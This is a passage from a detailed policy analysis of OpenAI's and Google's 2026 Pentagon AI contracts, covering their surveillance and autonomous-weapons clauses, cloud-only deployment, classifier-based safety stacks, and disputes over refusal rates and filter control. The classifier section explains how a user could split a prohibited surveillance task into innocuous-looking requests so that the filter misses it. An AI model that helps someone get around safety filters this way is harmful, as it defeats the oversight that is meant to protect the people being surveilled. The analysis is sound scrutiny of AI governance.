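Critics attacked the deal within hours. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the top app in Apple's App Store, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and some of his staff answered questions on X. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works part-time at OpenAI, wrote that the company was "not looking for loopholes" but conceded that "the devil is in the details".

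Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that Altman then asked Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, to rework the contract. Altman announced the new language on 2 March. He told employees that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" to announce the deal the previous Friday, and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Tillipman attributed the amendment to public backlash rather than a formal legal or governance review. OpenAI had insisted two days before the amendment that its contract already prevented mass surveillance, so the quick rewrite suggests that the February wording was weaker, or at least much less clear, than the company had claimed.

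### The ban on intentional domestic surveillance

The first March sentence forbids the department to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans ("U.S. persons and nationals"). It drops the words "unconstrained" and "private information". It also omits "mass", so on its face it forbids such surveillance of even one American, which goes further than OpenAI's own red line.

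But the sentence opens with "Consistent with applicable laws" and names the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act and FISA. Tillipman thought this phrase could either limit the ban to unlawful surveillance or simply reinforce it. She leaned toward the first reading because OpenAI's other limits also depend on laws and policies that the government interprets.

The breadth of the ban also supports her reading. A flat ban would stop the military from using the model to monitor a suspected spy in Virginia even with a court order. The department probably wouldn't have given up that use in a contract for "all lawful purposes".

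The second March sentence is the best argument against her reading because it is the only published sentence that seems to prohibit something the law allows. In it, "the Department understands" the limit to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including when it buys or uses "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Buying that information is generally legal, so the words about commercial data would add very little if the ban covered only illegal surveillance.

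*A Tale of Three Contracts*, by thezvi, quotes several commentators on the new language. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought it would go beyond current law if both sides applied it in good faith. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI. Charlie Bullock called the language a "significant improvement" on surveillance but noted that it did nothing about autonomous weapons.

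### Ways around the March language

Carson also described how a hostile department lawyer might get around the limit. The contract names FISA, whose definition of electronic surveillance mostly concerns intercepted communications, so the lawyer could argue that analyzing bought data is not "surveillance." "Tracking" and "monitoring" are harder to avoid, but the lawyer could say that both require watching someone over time, so a single question about who visited a particular mosque and booked a trip to New York would not count as either.

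These arguments are less convincing for a program that profiles phone owners from a year of purchased location records. Such a program follows individual people for a year, and it's hard to see how that isn't tracking. Carson's argument is stronger for one-off searches, but an agency could run thousands of them and assemble much the same profiles. The published text does not define when separate searches become monitoring.

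Tillipman warned that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could lead the two sides to disagree over whether the ban covers only purposeful monitoring of Americans or also information about them that a broader task produces. For example, an analyst might ask the model to identify everyone in contact with a foreign company and get an answer that includes 3,000 Americans. The analyst could truthfully say that the company was the target. Tillipman thought the qualifier might "swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defined domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable results. A lawyer consulted by the technologist Jeremy Howard also objected that the wording leaves out negligence and recklessness. A careless search that exposed information about thousands of Americans might not breach the contract.

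The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) cited a precedent for this worry. In 2013, a senator asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "Not wittingly". Documents leaked a few months later showed that the agency routinely collected such data.

The clause may also leave out some people who live in the United States. In FISA, "U.S. person" means mainly citizens and permanent residents. If the contract uses that definition, the clause does not cover a foreign student or engineer living in the country on a temporary visa, though the Fourth Amendment may protect them.

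Carson also thought "the Department understands" was weaker than writing that the limit "prohibits" something. That may be true, but the phrase could also help OpenAI because it puts the department's interpretation in writing. The department would have some trouble arguing later that it had understood the clause differently.

### Replies from OpenAI and the department

Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, argued that critics who did not trust the government to interpret laws and contracts honestly had no reason to think it would have obeyed Anthropic's contractual bans either. She was right that a customer willing to ignore a contract can ignore any wording in it. But in most contract disputes, each side thinks its own reading is reasonable, and an explicit ban leaves the government's lawyers fewer reasonable readings. The Decoder similarly wrote that Anthropic had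 wanted explicit exclusions to reduce the room for interpretation.

Mulligan made a more important error when asked on X whether the contract would let the department analyze commercially available data at scale. She replied that the department had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept responded by citing a declassified 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which describes how agencies, including parts of the Defense Department, collect such data. If her reply reflected what OpenAI believed during the negotiations, that would help explain why the February text did not mention purchased data.

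A defense official told Axios that the March language showed the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance'", and accused Anthropic of "personal vendettas". But according to Amodei, the department had wanted Anthropic to delete a phrase about analyzing bulk data. Days later, it accepted a sentence from OpenAI on much the same subject. Bullock was puzzled that the department would accept OpenAI's sentence after trying to punish Anthropic for a similar request.

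Tillipman's explanation was that the two companies differed on who would interpret their limits. Anthropic wanted bans that it could enforce even against uses the government considered lawful. OpenAI tied its limits to existing law and policy, which the government interprets first and often alone. This explanation fits the February text well, but it fits the sentence on commercial data less well unless the department reads that sentence as narrowly as Carson's hostile lawyer would. The department has reason to read it that way because Hegseth told it in his January memo to avoid usage restrictions that may limit lawful military applications.

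### The exclusion of the NSA

On 2 March, OpenAI also announced that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", would not use OpenAI's services. These agencies also include the Defense Intelligence Agency, which told Congress in 2021 that it bought location data. If the exclusion is binding, it could be OpenAI's strongest written protection against surveillance, because it depends on who uses the model, not on what they intend.

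This promise is probably not binding. OpenAI quoted contract language for the two surveillance sentences but not for this one. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that a real exclusion would be in the contract and not in a tweet. Carson didn't believe the contract contained one, because an exclusion would keep intelligence analysts from using OpenAI's tools during the war with Iran.

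OpenAI's website says that serving the excluded agencies would take "a new agreement", but Altman wrote that it would take a "follow-on modification". A modification could be much easier, since the parties had already amended the prototype agreement. Mulligan wrote that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place", so OpenAI apparently did not consider the exclusion permanent.

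Even a binding exclusion would cover only intelligence agencies, not all intelligence work. Military commands have their own intelligence staffs, and the February amendment allows OpenAI's engineers to work at combatant commands. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had an active $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command when it made the March announcement. The contract is consistent with the exclusion because Cyber Command is a combatant command, not an intelligence agency. But Cyber Command is close to the NSA. Paul Nakasone, who sits on OpenAI's board, used to run both at the same time.

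In August 2026, a top NSA official said that the agency wanted access to "all" of the companies' models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency has a key role in a voluntary government program for testing models, but its deputy director did not name the companies taking part. Testing a model is different from using it for intelligence work, so this is not evidence that OpenAI has dropped the exclusion.

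### Where the text is narrower than the red lines

| OpenAI's red line | Published limit | A use that may cross the red line but not the published limit |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information and no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | Thousands of one-off searches of bought data |
| No directing autonomous weapons | No independent direction where a rule requires human control | Selecting targets for an autonomous weapon that has passed the department's review |
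| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over decisions that a rule reserves for a person | Scoring people for loyalty where no rule requires a person to decide |

The gap between OpenAI's red lines and its contract is widest for weapons. The red line has no exception for autonomous weapons that comply with department policy, while the contract sentence covers only cases where a rule requires human control. Altman's first announcement, which promised "human responsibility for the use of force", was closer to the contract. Bloomberg Government described that promise as close to existing Pentagon policy and short of Anthropic's position. OpenAI relies mainly on cloud-only deployment to close the gap.

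The March language comes much closer to matching the red line on surveillance. OpenAI has published no comparable language on high-stakes decisions, which received less attention during the dispute.

OpenAI has since described the contract in stronger terms. In a reply included in a June document from Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) wrote that all three red lines are in the agreement "in addition to" a ban on illegal use. A spokesperson told The Intercept in September that the signed agreement reflects the red lines. The contract may contain stronger wording that the public has not seen, perhaps in the "System Oversight" section that the government redacted. It seems more likely that OpenAI was summarizing the published sentences generously. When critics attacked the February text, the company had good reason to publish any stronger wording it had, but it negotiated new terms instead.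 This is not conclusive, because secrecy rules might have prevented publication.

### The claim that the contract freezes current law

The February text relies so heavily on existing rules that changing those rules could weaken it. OpenAI responded that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". It claimed that the military's use of its models would still have to meet the old standards if the government loosened them.

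This would be a substantial protection because, as Tillipman pointed out, the department might then have to follow the earlier standards even if Congress amended FISA or the department rewrote Directive 3000.09. But she found only "limited support" for the claim in the published text.

The third sentence cites the directive as "dtd 25 January 2023", which is the only evidence that the parties had that version in mind. That sentence is about testing. The earlier sentence about human control refers to whatever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires" and gives no date, so it most naturally means the rules in force when the military uses the model. If the department dropped a requirement for human control, the contract's ban would no longer apply to the cases that requirement had covered, although the 2023 testing rules might still apply.

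The case for a freeze is even weaker for the surveillance sentences. They refer to "applicable" directives and laws, which usually means those that apply at the time. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are parts of names and don't show that the parties chose a version. Freezing FISA as Congress wrote it in 1978 would leave out Section 702, which Congress added 30 years later. The single dated citation may even weaken OpenAI's argument. It shows that the drafters knew how to specify a version, so a court could infer that they left the other rules undated on purpose.

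Other lawyers and critics mostly rejected the claim too. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concluded from Supreme Court precedent and a leading contract law treatise that OpenAI's understanding "appears to be incorrect". A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said nothing OpenAI had released would stop the government from changing the policies later.

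OpenAI's national security lead replied that the company had intended "all lawful use" to refer to the law at the time of signing. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the dispute, answered that contract law does not usually work that way. Intent can matter if both sides shared it, and emails or drafts from the negotiations might show that they did. But the department does not appear to have publicly endorsed OpenAI's interpretation, and one side's private understanding generally can't change what a contract means.

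A freeze would also cover only the text of the rules. The Justice Department could adopt a new reading of the same FISA provision, or the Defense Department could decide that a shorter test was still "rigorous". Tillipman wrote that any agreement between OpenAI and the government about what the law requires lasts only until the government changes its interpretation.

This question matters in practice because NSPM-11 ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 by 3 September 2026. If Hegseth has signed a looser version, OpenAI has a decent argument that its models must still pass the 2023 tests before the military deploys them in a weapon, but a much weaker one that the 2023 standard for human judgment still applies.

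### Whether the terms have changed since March

The parties had not signed the March language when Axios first reported it. OpenAI described it as an addition to the agreement, but no signed copy appears to be public.

On 1 May the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, to use their AI on classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use" and mentions none of OpenAI's limits. According to AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*, OpenAI confirmed that day that its agreement was the same one it had announced in early March. Although it comes from the company itself, this statement is the best public evidence that the May announcement did not replace the earlier terms. The early March date also suggests that the agreement included the new surveillance language.

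Congress could not confirm this. In her 6 July letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren wrote that the department had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond the permission for lawful operational use. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements, whether OpenAI's terms on 1 May matched those of 28 February, and whether the department had offered any of the companies terms that it did not offer Anthropic in February. She requested answers by 20 July, but no reply appears to be public.

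## OpenAI's technical controls and the dispute over refusals

In its February post, OpenAI said it would protect its red lines with technical controls as well as contract wording. It would run its models only in the cloud, keep "full discretion" over its safety stack, update its own classifiers, and have staff with security clearances "in the loop". These controls could matter more than the written limits, because a filter can stop a request before anyone argues about what the contract means. Tillipman thought the safety stack might be OpenAI's most meaningful protection.

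The only public evidence for most of these controls is OpenAI's own statements. None of the eight published contract sentences mentions cloud-only deployment, the safety stack or classifiers. The released contract amendment of 27 February does mention the embedded engineers, and its redacted "System Oversight" section may cover other controls. Some of OpenAI's statements described plans. In his post announcing the deal, Altman wrote that the company "will build technical safeguards" and that the department wanted them too, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026).

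### Running models only in the cloud

On a classified network, "the cloud" means approved data centers with no connection to the public internet. An officer's request travels from a classified workstation over the closed network to the model, and the answer comes back the same way. Under edge deployment, a copy of the model would run on a device in the field, such as a drone, and could keep working without a connection.

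Cloud deployment sends every request through a point where OpenAI could add a filter, and makes it easier to replace a model that turns out to be unsafe. Altman told staff at a meeting on 27 February that OpenAI would control which models it deployed and where, according to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026). Goldman relied on someone at the meeting and a written summary of it.

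Running a model in a data center does not necessarily give the vendor control over it. OpenAI can monitor the public version of ChatGPT from its own offices, but on a closed network it can monitor a model only if the department gives its cleared staff access to the running system. Anthropic had no such access to Claude Gov. OpenAI described its arrangement as "a safety stack that we run", which, if accurate, would be an improvement on Anthropic's position. No public record shows how much access OpenAI's staff have.

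### What classifiers could catch

OpenAI said it would not supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training, so the model itself could refuse a request, and the classifiers would also check it. A classifier estimates how likely an exchange is to fall into a prohibited category. If the estimate exceeds a chosen threshold, the system can block the exchange or flag it for human review.

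Classifiers work best when a request's text shows its purpose. If an analyst uploaded a list of phone advertising IDs and asked the model to name the owners who attended a protest, a classifier could block the request even if the government's lawyers had approved it. In that respect, the safety stack could protect OpenAI's red lines better than the contract does, since the government has a large say in what the contract means.

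The same analyst could avoid the filter fairly easily by splitting the work into requests that each look like ordinary analysis. One might ask where "device 4471" spends its nights, another which offices are near a certain point, and a third for a summary of someone's habits. OpenAI could look for patterns across many requests, but it would need stored records and permission to search them on a network where the department controls access. A classifier also can't monitor how an answer is used after someone copies it into another program.

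If prohibited requests are rare, as seems likely, even an accurate classifier would flag mostly permitted ones. Suppose staff make a million requests a day and 100 of them cross a red line. A classifier that catches 95% of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 95 real violations and about 10,000 permitted requests, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. If the system blocked everything it flagged, it would interrupt lawful work thousands of times a day. If people reviewed the flags first, OpenAI would need enough cleared reviewers to read about 10,000 classified exchanges daily. Raising the threshold for flagging would reduce mistaken flags but let more violations through, and a customer annoyed by refusals would naturally press for a higher threshold.

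OpenAI's claim that its setup would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed" is too strong. Its classifiers could show that the system had blocked the violations they detected, but they could not rule out others or show what the military did with the answers.

OpenAI's ability to update its classifiers is valuable because users find new ways around old filters. But on a closed network, someone has to bring each update in, normally after a security check. OpenAI does not have "full" discretion if the department can delay or reject an update.

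### Engineers and safety researchers with clearances

OpenAI promised that cleared engineers would work alongside the military and that cleared safety and alignment researchers, who study how models misbehave, would help improve the systems over time. The Intercept reported that, under the 27 February amendment, the engineers would help government employees set up and use the technology. The researchers are mentioned only in OpenAI's own statements.

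An engineer may notice a prohibited project earlier than a classifier would. If intelligence staff want to connect the model to a database of purchased location records, they might ask OpenAI's engineer to help build the connection. The engineer could then raise the matter with cleared managers before anyone ran a search.

However, "in the loop" does not mean that OpenAI's staff approve each request. A clearance also does not give someone access to every program on a network, so a unit could keep the engineers away from its most sensitive work. An engineer who did see a violation could not describe the classified details to colleagues without clearances, who may include most of the people deciding how OpenAI should respond. The engineers are also there to make the system useful to the officers they work beside, which makes it awkward for them to police those officers.

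Altman told employees on 3 March that the department would listen to OpenAI's expertise but did not want its opinion on whether military actions were good or bad ideas. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he said, according to an unnamed person cited in NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, a syndicated report. An engineer could presumably still raise a technical problem, such as the model confusing tractors with tanks, but would find it harder to object to a surveillance program in which the model worked perfectly.

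### Whether cloud-only deployment rules out autonomous weapons

In its February post, OpenAI said that its deal could not lead to fully autonomous weapons because these "would require edge deployment". Some of these weapons do need to run their software on board. A drone flying where an enemy jams radio signals can't reach a data center, and a gun with a second or two to stop an incoming missile has little time to do so.

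But DoD Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do without an operator, regardless of where its computer is. In the earlier example, a commander sends a group of drones to attack any warship in a marked area. The drones could send pictures by satellite to an OpenAI model in a data center, which would identify the warships and send back the targets. Ships move slowly enough that a delay of several seconds would hardly matter. The drones would be autonomous weapons under the directive because no person would review the targets, even though no OpenAI model would run on the drones themselves.

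A remote model can also contribute to targeting without any direct link to a weapon. Tillipman, citing the Washington Post, wrote that Claude was generating proposed targets for the Iran campaign through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which runs on classified networks. This suggests that a model far from the battlefield can do much of the work of choosing targets, though it is not evidence that Claude directed autonomous weapons, since people may have approved every target. If officers stopped reviewing the proposals, or reviewed them too quickly to notice mistakes, the model would in effect be choosing targets without running on a drone.

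OpenAI's argument about edge deployment is also narrower than its red line. The company promised that its technology would not "direct autonomous weapons systems", but the argument concerns only "fully autonomous weapons". A model that sent targets to a weapon from a data center might cross the red line without running on an edge device.

Besides cloud-only deployment, OpenAI cited its safety stack, the contract, existing law and its cleared staff as safeguards. In the warship example, the published contract and current law might both allow the attack, which would leave the safety stack as the main barrier. A classifier could probably detect a steady stream of pictures sent with requests to choose targets. Cloud-only deployment helps by keeping that classifier between the drones and the model, but it does not make such a weapon impossible.

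### If a safeguard blocks a lawful request

The contract permits use for all lawful purposes but also gives OpenAI full discretion over its filter. Tillipman asked which provision controls if the filter blocks a lawful request, and the published text does not resolve the question.

OpenAI could argue that there is no real conflict, because the department agreed to use a system that includes filters. The department could reply that this makes its permission almost worthless, because OpenAI could use its software to block uses that the contract permits. An unpublished clause may determine which term prevails.

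The best evidence for OpenAI is that, according to Goldman, Altman told staff hours before announcing the deal that the government would let OpenAI build its own safety stack and would not force it to make a model do a task the model had refused. This is a secondhand account of negotiations that were still under way, and neither OpenAI nor the department responded to Goldman's request for comment. That week the department was also insisting that OpenAI accept "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). The department may have agreed to the safety stack and model refusals alongside that term.

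Altman sounded less certain at the 3 March meeting. According to Business Today (2026), he hoped OpenAI would have the best models and that this would encourage the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." Tillipman took this to mean that the government tolerates the safety stack but is not bound by it. Altman's remarks don't quite prove that, because a department that had agreed not to override a filter could still be annoyed by it and buy from someone else. But they suggest that OpenAI's bargaining power depends on having a better model than its competitors.

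Hegseth's January memo supports the department's position. Tillipman reads the memo's demand for models free from usage policy constraints as covering filters and refusals as well as contract terms. But the department signed OpenAI's deal seven weeks later. Either it did not think the safety stack broke Hegseth's rule, or it accepted an exception, or the unpublished terms give it a way around a refusal.

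NSPM-11, the order the White House issued in June, makes OpenAI's position harder to defend. Section 2(c) denies companies the ability to block a system and requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The order defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure", so the department could call refusing a lawful request a failure. But it defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which is roughly what a safety stack is for.

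The order's definitions do not specify who should do the monitoring and correcting. In the essays by Nguyen and Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen took "steerable" to mean "steerable to the commander's intent", which gives the military the final say. A filter that the government could inspect and adjust would fit that reading fairly well, but one under OpenAI's full discretion would not. Google, by contrast, reportedly has a contractual duty to adjust its filters.

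NSPM-11 did not by itself change OpenAI's contract. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Tillipman said the administration would have to implement the policy contract by contract, and that she was waiting to see "what that looks like in a clause". Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, agreed that the result would depend on the wording officials negotiate. There is no good public evidence that the department has asked OpenAI to give up its discretion over the filters.

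Until that changes, a request the filter rejects would go unanswered, provided OpenAI actually runs the filter. But an officer could rephrase the question, ask an OpenAI engineer for help, or open a competitor's model on the same network, so a refusal can keep OpenAI's technology out of an operation without stopping the operation. Over time the department is more likely to get its way, because it can press OpenAI to loosen the filter and give its work to other suppliers if the company won't.

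Tillipman thought the department had accepted OpenAI's contract because its structure avoided the risk that a vendor would disable a system during an operation. But a safety stack that OpenAI runs at its own discretion would bring back part of that risk, because it could block individual requests. The department could avoid much of this problem by asking for a model that rarely refuses.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

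A contract document released to The Intercept contains that request. The news site reported in September 2026 that the document, labeled "P00003", was an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. Under it, OpenAI was to test and refine "Mission Models", which the document defines as models built for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates".

A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. It is hard to interpret without knowing which questions the testers chose. A cautious consumer model may refuse to tell a military doctor how a nerve agent spreads, and fixing that would lower the rate without making the model much more dangerous. A developer could also lower the rate by letting the model answer requests that cross a red line. A careful contract would set separate targets for permitted and prohibited requests. The passage that The Intercept quoted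 sets no number and does not limit the goal to lawful requests, and The Intercept found no description of the requests the department had in mind.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model". It could also describe a model with fewer mistaken refusals. More broadly, Khlaaf said that companies should not be deciding what limits apply in war, because those decisions are the obligations of states. That objection applies as much to OpenAI's discretion over its filters as to a request for weaker ones.

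OpenAI could still apply its classifiers to a model trained to refuse very few requests. "Minimal refusal rates" would therefore not prove that OpenAI had given up its safety stack, unless testers measured the whole system, including its filters. But such rates would be harder to reconcile with the company's February statement that it was "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work.

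### Whether OpenAI agreed to the phrase

The records and the later statements suggest different conclusions. In the released papers, a separate page signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February shows that they agreed to an expanded version of P00003. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts and told the department to leave out drafts. None of the documents it received is marked as a draft.

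A Justice Department lawyer representing the Defense Department in the lawsuit first confirmed that the document with the phrase was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that confirmation because the department needed more time to investigate. Days after that, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one but gave no date.

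OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said the document appeared to be an earlier draft proposed by the department, and that OpenAI had rejected the phrase and the department had agreed to remove it. A department spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase was not in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Bliss's denial is slightly narrower than Evans's, because it would still be true if the phrase had been in an earlier version that has since been replaced.

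Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to the under secretary for research and engineering, also suggested that the document might be a draft, but said he did not know exactly what it was or why the department had released it. He promised The Intercept a full account and then stopped answering its questions. Neither OpenAI nor the department supplied the final text.

The explanation that the text was a draft is plausible. Two versions of the same amendment could easily carry the same number, and a separate signature page does not show which version the parties signed. The lawyer's first answer may have relied on the same wrong file. Inventing a different final version would be risky for the government during a lawsuit in which a judge could order its release. But the two sides could have settled the matter by publishing one paragraph, and their failure to do so is a good reason not to treat the denial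 as proven.

According to OpenAI's draft explanation, the department asked for a model with minimal refusals. If that account is true, a vendor could get such a term removed, at least in February.

### How P00003 relates to the 27 February deal

P00003 and the deal for classified networks that Altman announced are separate changes to the same prototype agreement. The parties signed the page for P00003 three weeks before the classified deal, and three days before OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for the department's AI platform. Given the timing, P00003 may have been part of that rollout, but no released passage connects them.

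HigherGov lists the agreement's value as $1,999,999, one dollar more than at the original award. This is consistent with an amendment that changed the terms and not the budget, but the public contract data does not show what either version of P00003 contained.

P00003 and the later 27 February amendment both have a section headed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The section's text in P00003 includes the disputed phrase, but the government redacted all of the text in the amendment. Work on mission models therefore seems to have continued into the classified deal in some form. If Bliss is right, the redacted text does not use the words "minimal refusal rates", but it could contain a softer version of the same request, a numerical target, or nothing about refusals.

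Neither a later report on the lawsuit nor the corrected P00003 appears to be public. When The Intercept published its findings, it was also waiting for the government to release the other companies' classified-network contracts. The corrected P00003 would show whether OpenAI accepted the phrase on 6 February. Determining what OpenAI agreed to for classified networks would require the unredacted text of 27 February.

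## Google's agreement

On 27 April 2026, Google agreed to let the Defense Department use its Gemini models on classified networks. Neither side has published the text. Most of what the public knows about its wording comes from one anonymous source, whom the news site The Information cited the next day. According to that source, the department may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement includes a sentence on what the system "should not" do regarding mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Google has no veto and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

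### How well the terms are confirmed

A Pentagon official confirmed the deal, and a Google spokesperson said the company had amended its contract to provide API access, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive the answers.

The broad permission also has decent support. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports that a defense official confirmed the "lawful use" language, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cites an unnamed source who confirmed it. The other three terms appear to rest on The Information's source alone. Reuters could not verify The Information's report, according to The Standard's *Google signs classified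 AI deal with Pentagon The Information reports*.

It is also unclear which contract Google amended. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026) identified it as the $200 million contract, which would make it the 2025 prototype agreement, an OT. But according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, a Google spokesperson called the deal an extension of a November agreement. If the November agreement is a separate purchase under the FAR's commercial rules, Google's ordinary terms might fill some of the gaps, whereas under an OT Google has only the terms it negotiated. According to an analysis in Lawfare, nobody can tell whether a company's red lines are enforceable without knowing the type of contract.

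When The Intercept published its contract records in September, it was still waiting for Google's classified-network documents. They do not appear to have become public since, and there is no good public evidence that the terms have changed.

### "Any lawful government purpose"

OpenAI's permission also mentions operational requirements and safety protocols, though those words add little. Google's permission, as reported, has no such qualification. Its wording closely matches the draft clause that GSA published for civilian agencies seven weeks earlier, so government lawyers may have reused their own language.

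"Government" is also broader than "military". On its face, it would let the department run Gemini for another agency's purposes, such as sorting records for immigration officers. Unpublished sections of the agreement may limit who can use the system or what work the department can order.

The permission would also let an intelligence agency use Gemini to profile phone owners from a year of location records it had bought, unless another term prohibited it.

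### "Should not" and "shall not"

Only one reported term might prevent it. In that sentence, the parties agree that Gemini "is not intended for, and should not be used for" certain purposes. The sentence lists mass surveillance at home first and then autonomous weapons, with target selection as an example, and ends with the condition "without appropriate human oversight and control".

Contract prohibitions normally use "shall not" or "must not", and a party that violates one has broken the contract. "Should not" usually expresses a recommendation or an expectation. The FAR has long defined "shall" as imperative and "should" as an expected course of action to be followed unless inappropriate in the circumstances. Those definitions don't govern an OT, but they show how government buyers use the words.

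If the agreement said "shall not", Google could claim a breach if a unit had Gemini choose targets with nobody checking them. Because it says "should not", the department could admit doing this and argue that it had a good reason to depart from the usual expectation. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to experts, the sentence puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

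Google could argue that "should" is binding here, because "the parties agree" sounds like a commitment and courts sometimes read "should" as mandatory when the rest of a contract supports that reading. But the rest of this contract, as reported, mostly supports the department.

"Not intended for" is weaker still, because it describes the product without restricting how the buyer uses it.

The condition about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, the sentence does not even discourage mass surveillance of Americans when a supervisor approves the searches and reviews the results. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026) remarked that some people might object to such uses with or without oversight. Google could argue that the condition applies only to autonomous weapons, because those words are nearest to it, but its public statement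 has the same ambiguity.

Google's sentence covers more than OpenAI's in one respect. OpenAI's contract restricts the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, but only where a law or policy requires human control. Google's sentence applies whether or not another rule requires such control, and it expressly mentions target selection. It would therefore cover a model in a data center that selected warships as targets for a group of drones without appropriate human control. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Nolan that Google's agreement looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. That is probably right about the agreement's legal force, but not about the range of uses it names.

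### No right to "control or veto"

Under the third term, Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google could therefore hardly argue that the contract's "should not" was meant as a prohibition.

In the location-data example, Google might complain that the agency was conducting domestic mass surveillance. The department could reply that officials were overseeing the work. Even if the oversight was poor, the department could say that the contract only discouraged the program and that Google could not veto a lawful program.

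The sentence about surveillance and weapons still has some uses. If Gemini mistook a bus for a missile launcher and an unsupervised weapon destroyed the bus, Google could cite the sentence as evidence that it had never offered the model for that use. This might protect Google from a claim that its product was defective, though it would not protect the people on the bus. A cautious military lawyer might also advise a commander against a use that the supplier has described as unintended. Google's staff could cite the sentence when asking the department what it was doing with Gemini.

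The reported wording denies Google a veto only over lawful decisions, so it does not stop Google from objecting to an unlawful one. But the government decides first whether a use is lawful, and Google may never learn of a use on a classified network.

### Who controls the filters

The fourth term reportedly requires Google to help adjust Gemini's safety settings and filters at the government's request. For example, if a filter kept blocking questions about the blast radius of a bomb, the department could ask Google to help loosen it. OpenAI, by contrast, says it can decide how to run its safety stack.

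| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Control over filters | Must help adjust them at the government's request | "Full discretion" |
| If a filter blocks a lawful request | The department can ask Google to change the filter | The published text does not settle who prevails |
| Evidence | The Information's anonymous source | OpenAI's public statements, but none of its published contract sentences |

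Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove a safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. Bullock also cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other sections might undermine its assurances. The difference between the companies could therefore be smaller than it looks.

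"Help adjust" could also mean less than Bullock's reading. Google already lets ordinary developers change the thresholds of some Gemini filters, so part of this duty may be routine customer support. But those developers choose from the options that Google offers. If the department can request changes that Google doesn't offer anyone else, it has much more power over the model. The reported terms do not limit what it can request, set a deadline for Google to act or give Google a right to refuse.

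The words "settings and filters" may not cover refusals that come from training. GSA's March draft required vendors to stop discretionary refusals but not to retrain their models. If Google's agreement works similarly, Gemini might still decline some requests even after Google loosened every filter. But Google may be willing to go further. In a February message to colleagues, included in Turner (2026), *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, the research scientist Alex Turner cited reports that Google had already "removed some model-level restrictions" for the military's unclassified work.

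The filter duty addresses whether the model has to answer, which a bare "any lawful use" clause leaves open. The department had proposed that OpenAI develop models with "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI told The Intercept it had rejected that wording. The department may not need such a target with Google, because it can ask for changes whenever a filter interferes with its use of the model. This arrangement also fits NSPM-11, issued less than six weeks later, better than OpenAI's discretion does.

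### Google's earlier limits on military work

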